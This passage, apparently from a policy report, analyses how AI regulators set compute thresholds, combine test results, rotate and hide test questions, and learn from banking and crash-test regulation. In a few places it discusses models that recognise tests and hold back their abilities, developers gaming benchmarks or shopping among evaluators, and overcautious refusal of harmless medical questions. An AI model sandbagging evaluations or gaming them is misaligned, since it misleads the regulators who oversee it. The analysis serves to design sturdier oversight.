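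A trigger based on user numbers would cover widely used models, even ones that were cheap to train. It works well for duties about everyday harm, where the damage grows with the number of people affected. It works badly for weapons, since one user may be enough to cause the harm. It also comes too late for duties that should apply before release, and nobody can count the users of a model that people download and run on their own computers.

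### How better training methods wear down a compute minimum

A fixed compute threshold misses more dangerous abilities as training methods become more efficient. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, one that takes C operations today will take C/gᵗ after t years. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and g is 3. It then takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2027, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029. The ability would fall below California's threshold within a year and the EU's within three.

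Most Claude models released in 2026 reportedly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If that figure includes all the later training that California counts, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, and releasing them does not trigger the duty to publish a report. The law would still cover Anthropic as long as it had trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A spending threshold weakens even faster, because chips also get cheaper. If training methods become three times as efficient in a year and the price of an operation falls by 30%, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $23 million a year later. By contrast, more companies pass a fixed revenue threshold as the industry grows.

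A compute threshold is hard to update because its two purposes require opposite changes. A legislator has to lower it every year to keep covering the same dangerous ability, but has to raise it as companies train with more compute if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, as the EU's definition implies. A law could use two thresholds, a falling one for cheap duties such as incident reporting and a rising one for the expensive duties it reserves for the most advanced models.

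Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

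## Combining several independent measures

Minimum duties limit the damage from a wrong score but do not correct it. A regulator that uses several measures may also notice the mistake, because one test can reveal a danger that another misses. The likelihood of this depends on how the rule combines the results and whether the tests tend to fail together.

### Four ways to combine two tests

A rule based on two tests can impose duties if either test indicates a risk, or only if both do. It can also compare the average score with a cut-off, or let officials judge the full set of results. Requiring a model to reach a pass mark on every test works like the first option, since one failure is enough to stop the model.

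Suppose a regulator uses two tests, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the tests' errors are independent, a dangerous model that passes one test is no more likely than other dangerous models to pass the second. If the regulator flags any model that fails either test, it misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous models. But a harmless model must now pass both tests, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, so the regulator wrongly flags 19% of harmless models.

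Errors are often correlated. If each test makes a certain error with probability p, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both tests make it is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7 within each group, then 15.2% of dangerous models get past both tests (0.04 + 0.7 × 0.16). Both tests wrongly flag 7.3% of harmless models (0.01 + 0.7 × 0.09), and at least one test flags 12.7% of them (10 + 10 − 7.3).

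| Rule | Dangerous models missed, independent errors | Missed, correlation of 0.7 | Harmless models flagged, independent errors | Flagged, correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Either alarm is enough | 4% | 15% | 19% | 13% |
| Both must raise an alarm | 36% | 25% | 1% | 7% |
| Average of the two scores | 12% | 19% | 3% | 10% |

The last row assumes that both tests measure the same danger and that scores follow a bell curve.

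A correlation of 0.7 between two tests' misses can have a simple cause. Suppose that 15 of 100 dangerous models recognise tests and hold back. Both tests miss these 15, and each misses 5 others for unrelated reasons. Each test alone therefore misses 20 models, while slightly more than 15 escape both. Adding more tests of the same kind would still miss the 15 that hold back. Weaker evidence of a different kind would help more. If user reports expose half of all dangerous models, including half of those that hold back in tests, the share missed by both the tests and the reports falls below 8%.

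Independence alone does not make an additional measure useful. A coin toss is independent of every test, and a regulator that also treated heads as an alarm would cut one test's miss rate from 20% to 10%, but it would flag 55% of harmless models.

Officials who judge the whole profile can use more of the information than a fixed rule does. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous and the two tests make independent errors:

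| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests raise an alarm | 6.4 | 0.9 | 88% |
| Only one does | 3.2 | 16.2 | 16% |
| Neither does | 0.4 | 72.9 | 0.5% |

These differences justify different responses, such as full duties after two alarms and a closer examination after one. But if the tests' errors are correlated at 0.7, only 53% of the models with two alarms are dangerous, hardly more than the 47% after an alarm from a single test. Officials who assume that the tests are independent will trust their agreement far too much.

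A panel's error rates, unlike those in the first table, cannot be worked out in advance. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if they must rely on opaque judgement. A regulator can reduce this problem by giving the panel anonymous files on models whose abilities the regulator already knows and counting the panel's mistakes. It can also publish the reasons for each decision.

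### What an average hides

Averaging works well for tests of the same danger because bad luck on one test often cancels out good luck on the other. The average of two independent tests therefore produces fewer false passes and fewer false failures than either test alone.

Averaging works badly for tests of different dangers, because a low score on one test does not reduce the danger measured by another. Suppose that regulatory duties apply to models with an average score of at least 50. A model that scores 85 on a test of how much it can help with cyberattacks and 10 on a similar test for biological weapons averages 47.5, so the duties don't apply to it. They do apply to a model that scores 51 on both tests, although that model is much less useful to a hacker.

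At the end of 2006, the Swiss bank UBS had capital equal to only 1.7% of its assets, but it looked sound on two other measures. Its capital, valued at stock market prices, was high relative to its risk-weighted assets, and it had few loans relative to its deposits. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), a Bank of England paper, points out that a formula combining all three measures would have weakened the warning from the low capital ratio. UBS later needed substantial support from the Swiss authorities.

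A rule can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each danger. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes approving an AI system for high-risk use only if it reaches the required level on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Weighted averages could still be used for low-risk administrative uses. The distinction is sensible, but separate cut-offs produce many false alarms. If each of the five assessments wrongly fails 10% of harmless systems and the errors are independent, the rule rejects 41% of harmless systems. A regulator could accept that error rate if a failed assessment led to an investigation, but could hardly justify banning systems on that basis.

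### A simple ratio against complex risk weights

Banking offers evidence on whether one simple measure can do better than a complex one or a combination. The simple measure is the *leverage ratio*, a bank's capital divided by its total assets, with no weighting for risk. A bank with €60 million of capital and €1,000 million of assets has a leverage ratio of 6%, however risky the assets are.

In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that simple rules often beat complex ones when people know too little about the future. They looked at about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 failed or needed government intervention. These banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', but their risk-weighted capital ratios had not been significantly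 different. In a statistical model that included both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure.

Among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed, however, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggest that US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, or that risk weights may work better for banks with simple businesses. Other studies also find that which ratio predicts failure better depends on the circumstances. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang analysed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio did better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) found the risk-weighted ratio superior under some conditions.

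The large-bank result does not show that banks' internal models were worse than a plain ratio, because the complex system that Haldane and Madouros criticised had hardly begun to affect the data. According to the Bank of England's 2014 paper, which extended the same research, the risk-weighted figures for 2005 and 2006 still followed Basel I, which used a few fixed categories.

Another of their experiments is more useful to someone designing a combined score. They fitted a formula to five standard indicators of a bank's health: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They then used it to predict failures among 4,279 other US banks, and repeated this with 10,000 random samples. When they fitted the formula to only 100 banks, it did worse than each indicator alone, and even worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it did better than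 that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity.

At the failure rate in these data, 1,000 banks include about 52 failures. An AI regulator has far fewer severe incidents to learn from, so it should not expect to find reliable weights for a formula that predicts them. Separate cut-offs don't require weights, although someone still has to choose each cut-off.

### One measure or several

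The 2014 paper compared the leverage ratio with a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, using data on 116 large banks, of which 42 failed. A bank received a red flag if its leverage ratio was below 4.1% or the stock market value of its capital was below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets. Remaining banks were cleared if they had less than $177 billion of funding from financial markets and other large lenders. The rest received a red flag only if their loans exceeded 1.4 times their deposits.

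| Method | Failed banks flagged | Surviving banks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 35% |
| Four questions | 82% | 50% |
| The same without the question on funding | 87% | 63% |

If these rates held for all 116 banks, the four questions would identify about three more failing banks than the leverage ratio alone, but would also wrongly flag about 11 more survivors. The questions would be the better choice if missing a failing bank did more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

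The four questions also did not flag Wachovia, a large US bank that failed partly because of its exposure to risky mortgages. None of them measured that exposure, but a supervisor who looked at the bank's loans could have noticed it. This supports letting officials raise an alarm when the formula does not.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier*, tested combinations more systematically on 76 banks with over $100 billion in assets. They used three measures from the end of 2006: the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted capital ratio and the net stable funding ratio, which measures whether a bank has enough funding that will last a year. They classed a bank as likely to fail if it fell below the threshold for any one measure. They set targets for the share of failing banks to catch, from 5% to 95%, and for each target searched for the thresholds that wrongly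 flagged the fewest survivors.

Up to a target of 80%, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three measures together. Above that, the combination produced fewer false alarms. It also allowed a lower threshold for each measure, because no single measure had to catch almost every failing bank. These were the best thresholds for catching 85%:

| Measure | Threshold if used alone | Threshold in the combination |
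|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

Part of this advantage is automatic, because anyone choosing three thresholds can set two of them so low that they have no effect. The combination therefore cannot do worse than its best single measure on the data used to choose the thresholds. For this reason, the paper also tested its rules on banks not used to set the thresholds. With only 76 banks, all facing the same crisis, the exact thresholds deserve little trust.

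The two Bank of England studies are compatible, because Haldane and Madouros objected mainly to risk calculations with thousands or millions of estimated values, while Buckmann and colleagues combined three simple thresholds. One simple measure is a good choice for a regulator that can accept missing one failure in five. That miss rate is too high for AI models that could help someone build a weapon, so several simple measures are better there than one measure or a complicated formula.

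Buckmann and colleagues also looked for signs of Goodhart's law. In North America, where banks had to meet a minimum leverage ratio before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better. Elsewhere, where only the risk-weighted ratio was regulated, the leverage ratio was the better predictor. In both cases, the better predictor was the measure that banks had less reason to game, though regional differences in risk could also explain the pattern.

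The two ratios also make each other harder to game. If the bank with €60 million of capital lowers its risk estimates, its risk-weighted ratio improves but its leverage ratio stays at 6%. If it swaps €200 million of government bonds for ordinary company loans, its leverage ratio stays at 6%, but its risk-weighted assets rise from €600 million to €800 million and its risk-weighted ratio falls from 10% to 7.5%, below the 8% minimum. Haldane and Madouros acknowledged that banks could game a leverage ratio used alone, and suggested putting the two ratios on a more equal footing.

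Pretraining loss and capability tests could complement each other in a similar way, because capability tests detect gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses. Kaplan writes that a complete scheme for pacing AI development would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss. Pairing the two measures would address the missed gains, but a company could still manipulate either result.

### Why more benchmarks may add little

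AI developers report results on dozens of benchmarks, but those results may not be independent. In the index proposed for the EU, one component accounts for 69% of the variation across four benchmarks. It would account for 25% if the benchmarks were unrelated and equally variable, and 100% if they all ranked and spaced the models identically. A correlation of about 0.59 between every pair of benchmarks would produce a 69% share. Some of the other 31% is noise, such as that caused by the reasoning models' unfinished answers.

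Scores may agree because the benchmarks correctly measure the same ability or because they share a fault, and the 69% doesn't show which. In either case, a fifth set of exam questions would mostly repeat the results of the first four. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this overlap to place models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulty on a single scale. More benchmarks of this kind can make a model's position on that scale more precise, but they won't reveal a danger that depends on something other than general ability.

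Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a second trigger for the EU's systemic-risk classification. Capability benchmarks would identify the strongest models, and safety benchmarks would identify models that are prone to causing harm or easy to misuse, including weaker ones. For example, OpenAI's MakeMePay tests whether one AI can persuade another to hand over money, a skill that a mathematics exam would not detect.

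Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. Many cover only a narrow problem, and some rely on questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Safety tests with the same label can also rank models in nearly opposite orders, so adding one at random may bring in more noise than information.

### What makes measures independent

Two measures are useful together if a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake in the other more likely. Using different questions only partly achieves this. If the same software cuts off long answers in both tests, a model that reasons at length will fail both. If one AI model grades both tests, its blind spots affect both scores. Cotra points out that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. If it did, gaming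 could explain good results on all of these benchmarks.

Evidence from different sources is more likely to fail for different reasons:

| Evidence | What it observes | How it can miss a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Answers to fixed tasks | Unsuitable tasks, or a model that recognises the test |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model as an adversary would | What skilled people can make the model do | Too little time, or no expert in the right field |
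| User trial | Whether people perform a task better with the model | Too few participants, or the wrong ones |
| Incident records | Harm after release | Harm that comes too late or that nobody reports |
| Reach | How many people use the model | Harm that a single user can cause |

Reach is the measure least like a test. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) defines it as the number of people who interact directly with a model, whether through an app or other software, and proposes it as a separate criterion for risks such as bias. A developer cannot change its user numbers by writing poor test instructions. But reach cannot confirm or correct a test of whether a model helps with weapons, because it measures a different source of risk.

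Different kinds of evidence can still fail for the same reason. If a developer gives evaluators a weaker model than the one it releases, the benchmark, the red team and the user trial will all miss the same danger. Only incident records or tests of the released model can expose it. Two evaluators may also make the same mistake if both rely on the developer's account of how to operate the model. Giving each evaluator separate access to the model and its records would help. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

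A regulator can check whether two tests make independent errors. Suppose it runs both on 20 models known to have dangerous skills, including some trained to hide them, and each test misses 20% of the models. On average, both tests would miss the same model about 0.8 times if their errors were independent, and about three times if the correlation were 0.7. Twenty models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but several shared misses would be a good reason to replace one of the tests with a different kind of evidence.

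### What extra measures cost

Suppose a benchmark is cheap and a user trial costs €1 million per model. Trials for all 100 models in the earlier example would cost €100 million. Testing only the 17 models that the benchmark flags would reduce this to €17 million. But dangerous models that the benchmark clears would then never get a trial, so a model would be identified as dangerous only if both tests flagged it. With the error rates used above, this procedure misses 36% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for the benchmark alone.

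Vanschoren also recommends testing in stages, but with safeguards that reduce this problem. All models would take cheap capability tests and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. A weak model would still go on to the expensive stage if the first tests raised concerns or if its developer intended it for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis. A regulator can also lower the first cut-off. If the benchmark then misses only 5% of dangerous models but flags 40% of harmless ones, about 46 models need the trial, and the full procedure misses 24% of dangerous models. The regulator could also test a random sample of the cleared models to check whether the first stage works.

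Shared software and open benchmarks, which Vanschoren favours, would lower costs further, but they would also make it more likely that different measures contain the same errors. A regulator could use them for the cheap first stage and pay for separately designed methods in the second, where it needs independent results.

Using several measures also produces conflicting results. In the earlier example with independent errors, the two tests disagree about 19 of the 100 models. If the law does not specify what happens next, the developer can cite the favourable result and the regulator can cite the unfavourable one. As with a grey zone, the law should set a deadline for further testing and name the duties that apply in the meantime.

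If developers may choose who tests their models, independent errors among evaluators make it easier to get a dangerous model cleared. Suppose that every approved evaluator misses 20% of dangerous models, that their errors are independent, and that one clearance is enough. A developer that tries two evaluators and submits only the better result has a 36% chance of getting a dangerous model cleared. With five evaluators the chance is 67%, so adding evaluators weakens the rule, much as rating shopping weakened credit ratings. If the regulator instead receives all five results and investigates if any evaluator flags the model, the chance that the model avoids investigation is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

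## Changing the tests and keeping them secret

Using several measures gives little extra protection if developers know every question in advance. They can fix only what the questions cover, which takes less work than making the whole model safe. Regulators can make this less worthwhile by replacing the questions regularly, hiding them until the test, or leaving developers unsure what will count most.

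### Cars with one strong side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, introduced a new crash test. Only the outer quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph, as it might hit a tree. The impact bypasses the main structure that absorbs other frontal crashes. The institute ran the test on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned the top rating of "good".

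For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had a good rating on the driver's side:

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The RAV4's structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side, and the door came open. Once engineers removed the bumper covers, the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides, so an inspection would have missed that they held up worse on the untested one. Their makers had probably used thicker or different metal only near the driver.

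The engineers ran an older test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Many countries where people drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car, so companies that sell worldwide have to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the narrower test. Two cars are a small sample, but the results suggest that manufacturers could protect passengers and did so where a test required it.

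The manufacturers had not cheated, since the institute had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* credits the ratings with making real crashes less harmful. A narrow test can do some good while giving a false impression of what it doesn't measure. In 2017 the institute added a passenger-side test and made an acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). For roof strength, the institute tests only one side of each car but picks that side at random, so manufacturers have to reinforce both, as Mays reported for Cars.com.

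Schools respond to predictable tests in a similar way. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that American pupils did better on the skills that had made up a larger part of earlier state tests, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on those skills.

### When to announce the questions

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses a model of drivers and police to show that secrecy can also backfire. The police can watch G of a road's Z miles. Speeding on a mile is worth V to a driver, and the fine is K. If the police hide, the expected fine for speeding on any mile is K × G/Z, and the driver obeys the limit everywhere if that is more than V and nowhere if it is less. If the police announce their positions, the driver slows down on the G watched miles, as long as K is more than V, and speeds on the rest. Hiding is therefore better when the expected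 fine is more than V. When it is less, hiding has no effect, but announcing can still make G miles safe.

In an exam, the miles correspond to the things a pupil could learn. Lazear concludes that an examiner should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test requires. Pupils who learn easily will cover more of the subject if the examiner is less specific.

The same reasoning applies to two AI developers whose models each have 100 possible safety faults. Fixing a fault costs one developer €0.4 million and the other €1 million. The regulator can test each model for 20 faults and charges a penalty for each one it finds. The table shows how many of the 200 faults the developers fix if their only aim is to keep their costs down.

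| Penalty per fault found | All 20 tests announced | All 20 hidden | 10 announced, 10 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.5 million | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| €3 million | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| €4 million | 40 | 100 | 110 |
| €8 million | 40 | 200 | 110 |

With a penalty of €3 million, hidden tests impose an average penalty of 0.2 × €3 million = €0.6 million per unfixed fault. The developer with low costs fixes everything and the other fixes nothing. Announcing half the tests gives the worst result at this penalty, because ten hidden tests spread over 90 faults are too few to make either developer fix the unannounced faults. Announcing half is best only when the penalty is between €3.6 million and €5 million.

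A regulator should therefore hide its questions only if it can test a large share of the possible faults or impose heavy penalties. That favours secrecy for automated tests, but for costly trials with human participants it may be better to announce what they will cover. The model also depends on developers being able to list their possible faults. Developers cannot prepare for a danger that nobody has thought of, whether or not the test is secret.

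### Hiding the weights

A regulator can also announce what it will test without revealing how much each part will count. As early as 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended keeping civil service candidates unsure which parts of a subject their exam would cover, so that they would study all of it.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analysed an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. Only the worker knows which task he finds easier. If the employer announces a fixed rate of pay for each task, the worker concentrates on the easier one. Letting the worker choose from several such contracts does not get both types of worker to work at both tasks. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task. A worker who dislikes risk then divides his effort more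 evenly to insure against an unlucky draw.

Suppose a developer has 100 weeks of engineering time to spend on protection against cyberattacks and biological misuse. Each week adds 1.2 points to its cybersecurity score or 1 point to its biosecurity score. The regulator either announces equal weights or tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which score counts for 80% of the total.

| How the developer spends its time | Equal weights | Cybersecurity counts 80% | Biosecurity counts 80% |
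|---|---|---|---|
| All on cybersecurity | 60 | 96 | 24 |
| Half on each | 55 | 58 | 52 |

With equal weights, the developer gets the highest total by ignoring biology. With the coin toss, ignoring biology still gives 60 points on average. But if the pass mark is 50, that strategy would fail half the time, while dividing the work evenly guarantees a pass.

Secrecy fails in this model under three conditions. If the employer knows as much as the worker about which task is easier, a transparent contract can get him to balance his effort with less risk. If the worker hardly minds risk, he will still concentrate on the easier task. If the employer does not much need both tasks done, balanced effort is not worth the extra pay workers want for accepting uncertainty. Random weights work best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, strongly dislikes risk and can expect his work to be measured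 accurately.

When there is a pass mark, uncertainty about the weights can make a weak developer gamble, even though it makes a strong one careful. If the developer has only 80 weeks, dividing them evenly gives it 46 or 42 points, so it is certain to fail. Spending them all on cybersecurity gives it 77 or 19, so it has an even chance of passing. A separate pass mark for each danger avoids this problem, and the regulator then has no weights to hide. Random weights are more useful within one danger, where there are too many topics to test them all.

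### What the Federal Reserve tells banks

The US Federal Reserve has had to decide how much to reveal about its annual stress test, which estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in an imaginary recession. Since 2020 the result has directly determined part of the bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% at its lowest point in the test, the bank needs a buffer of 3 percentage points, plus an amount for a year's dividends. As in an official AI evaluation, the regulator chooses the method and applies it to everyone.

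The Fed used to publish the recession scenario in advance but never fully disclosed the models that calculate the losses. Banks complained that they could not predict the resulting capital requirements or plan for them, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing full documentation of the models every year and inviting comments on scenarios and important model changes. It argued that banks would then understand how much capital each line of business requires, which could help them lend more. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also objected to the "absence of any meaningful appeals process".

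Barr (2025) makes the strongest case against disclosure in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He expects banks to buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to make themselves look safer on the test date. He also expects them to complain about every assumption that raises their requirements but not about those that are too lenient, so that years of comments push capital down. If all banks copy the Fed's models, they may also buy the same assets and stop looking for risks that the models miss. The Fed cannot make a model secret again after publishing it.

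Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show that banks can invest badly whether regulators disclose their stress-test models or keep them secret. A bank that knows the models will invest too much in assets whose risk the models understate. A bank that does not know them may avoid good investments for fear of failing. The regulator can sometimes keep the models secret and reduce this caution by making the test easier. But according to the two economists' summary of their work, Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), disclosure is better if banks differ greatly and all face the same pass mark, because an easier test also encourages reckless banks. An AI developer that fears failing an unknown safety test could be similarly overcautious and train its model to refuse harmless medical questions.

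Barr also warned that public review would make the test slow to change, and some evidence for this soon appeared. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' stress test buffers until 2027 so that it could take public comments on the models into account. The 2026 test mostly reused the 2025 models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the frozen buffers outdated. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the June results showed the smallest fall in the banks' total capital since 2020 but changed no bank's buffer.

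On 30 September the Fed adopted the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed expects its changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements. Averaging also delays the response to real danger. If a bank's projected loss rises from 3 to 5 percentage points, its buffer at first rises only to 4. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, would rather the Fed stopped using the test to set capital and kept it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

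Nobody knows yet how much banks will game the disclosed models, because the Fed has not yet set any bank's capital using results from models that have gone through public comment. Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion, but that figure reflects more lenient modelling, not gaming. The Fed says the reforms will not materially change overall capital requirements.

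### Fresh questions for AI models

Some AI benchmarks already renew or hide their questions to limit contamination. LiveCodeBench, the coding benchmark in Magic's safety policy, takes problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data. An early DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems one contest site published from September 2023 onwards than on older ones, which suggests it had seen some of the older problems in training.

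LiveBench takes its questions from recent competitions, research papers and news articles. Its makers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, and so the whole set in about six months, and they keep the newest questions private for a while. They use only questions whose answers a computer can check, which makes new ones quick to mark but leaves out tasks that need human judgement.

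ARC-AGI keeps some of its puzzles secret. When OpenAI's o3 took the first version in December 2024, it scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles and 75.7% on 100 hidden ones. This seven-point gap is weak evidence of contamination, because with only 100 hidden puzzles, chance typically moves the difference by almost five points, and the hidden puzzles may also have been slightly harder. A better comparison uses new questions written to match the old ones. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for a popular test of primary-school arithmetic. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%, while the leading models did about as well on the new questions as on the old ones.

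Test questions do not stay secret if the model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer receives every question. ARC-AGI therefore has a "semi-private" set for such models and a fully private set for models that the benchmark's makers can run themselves. A regulator that wants a *held-out test*, one whose questions the developer has not seen, has to run the model on computers the regulator controls or retire each question after one test.

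Replacing test questions protects against leaks but not necessarily against saturation, because new questions of the same kind will be just as easy for a model that has mastered the skill. The whole ARC-AGI benchmark has been replaced twice with a harder one, and the third version uses games instead of the original puzzles. A cut-off written for the old version no longer means anything after a change like that.

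### China's question banks

China has a safety test with pass marks that is designed to be updated. Its technical document TC260-003, issued in 2024, sets security requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. In 2025 the requirements became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials rely on its requirements when deciding whether to register a service.

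The 2024 document asks each company to build three question banks and update them at least once a month:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, covering 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

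The 31 risks include discrimination and privacy violations as well as content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. The limit on refusals is a good idea whatever one thinks of the list, because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse almost everything.

Monthly updates let the banks keep up with new topics and new tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The company still knows the questions, because it writes them and either runs the assessment itself or hires someone to run it. The company can also draw another sample if it dislikes the result. If a model gives acceptable answers to 89% of a bank of 2,000 questions, it has about a 9% chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000. Over ten draws, it has a 60% chance of passing at least once. Provincial offices of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China,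 also test models before registration, and those tests are harder to prepare for.

### Comparing scores when the questions change

If a model scores 60% this year and last year's model scored 70%, it may be weaker, or the new questions may be harder. Exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions, called *anchor items*, in successive versions. They then use *item response theory*, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In the version used in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

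P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

As a simple example, every question in a test has a difficulty of 0, a is always 1, and the legal cut-off is 70%. That corresponds to an ability of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The regulator then replaces 80 of the 100 questions and keeps 20 as anchors. A new model gets 82% of the anchors right, so its ability is about 1.5. It gets only 62% of the new questions right, which puts their difficulty at about 1.0. The regulator can now work out what a model exactly at the old cut-off would score:

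| | Ability | 20 anchors | 80 new questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the cut-off | 0.85 | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| New model | 1.5 | 82% | 62% | 66% |

The regulator has to lower the cut-off from 70% to 51% to keep it at the level the law intended. If the cut-off stayed at 70%, the new model would score below it despite being well above that level.

Leaked anchors would distort this calculation. If the new model had memorised enough of them to score 95%, the regulator would overestimate its ability, conclude that the new questions were extremely hard and lower the cut-off to 27%. In a safety test, that would let through models far below the intended standard. Twenty anchors are also too few, because chance alone typically moves a model's score on them by about nine points.

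AI regulators can check whether a new version of a test is harder by running an old model on both versions. Exam boards can't do this with pupils, who learn between exams, but a stored copy of a model stays the same. If an old model scores 73% on the first version and 55% on the second, the questions must be harder. A regulator can keep several reference models of different strengths and run them on every new version before any developer takes it. It has to store the models itself or get a guarantee of lasting access, because companies withdraw old models. It also has to add stronger ones as the questions get harder.

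The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to whole benchmarks. It gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, as described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. About 40 benchmarks and 200 models are enough to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other results connect them. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

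The index handles the addition and retirement of benchmarks well, but it would make a poor legal cut-off on its own. It shares the faults of its benchmarks, including that models can be trained to do well on them. Its results also depend on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly reflect mathematics and programming, but not on an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Adding new results can also change the estimates for old models. A law based on such a scale would need to freeze each model's score on the day of the decision, or a developer could gain or lose duties without changing anything.

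### A schedule for replacing questions

A regulator with a bank of 400 questions could start with these rules:

| Choice | Possible rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often to change questions | Every three months, and immediately after a known leak | Leading models change within months |
| How many to replace | 100, starting with the oldest | No question lasts more than a year, and 300 remain as anchors |
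| When to publish old questions | Three months after their last use, with answers and results | Outsiders can find faulty marking |
| What never to publish | Questions that could help someone build a weapon | Reviewers with security clearance can check them instead |

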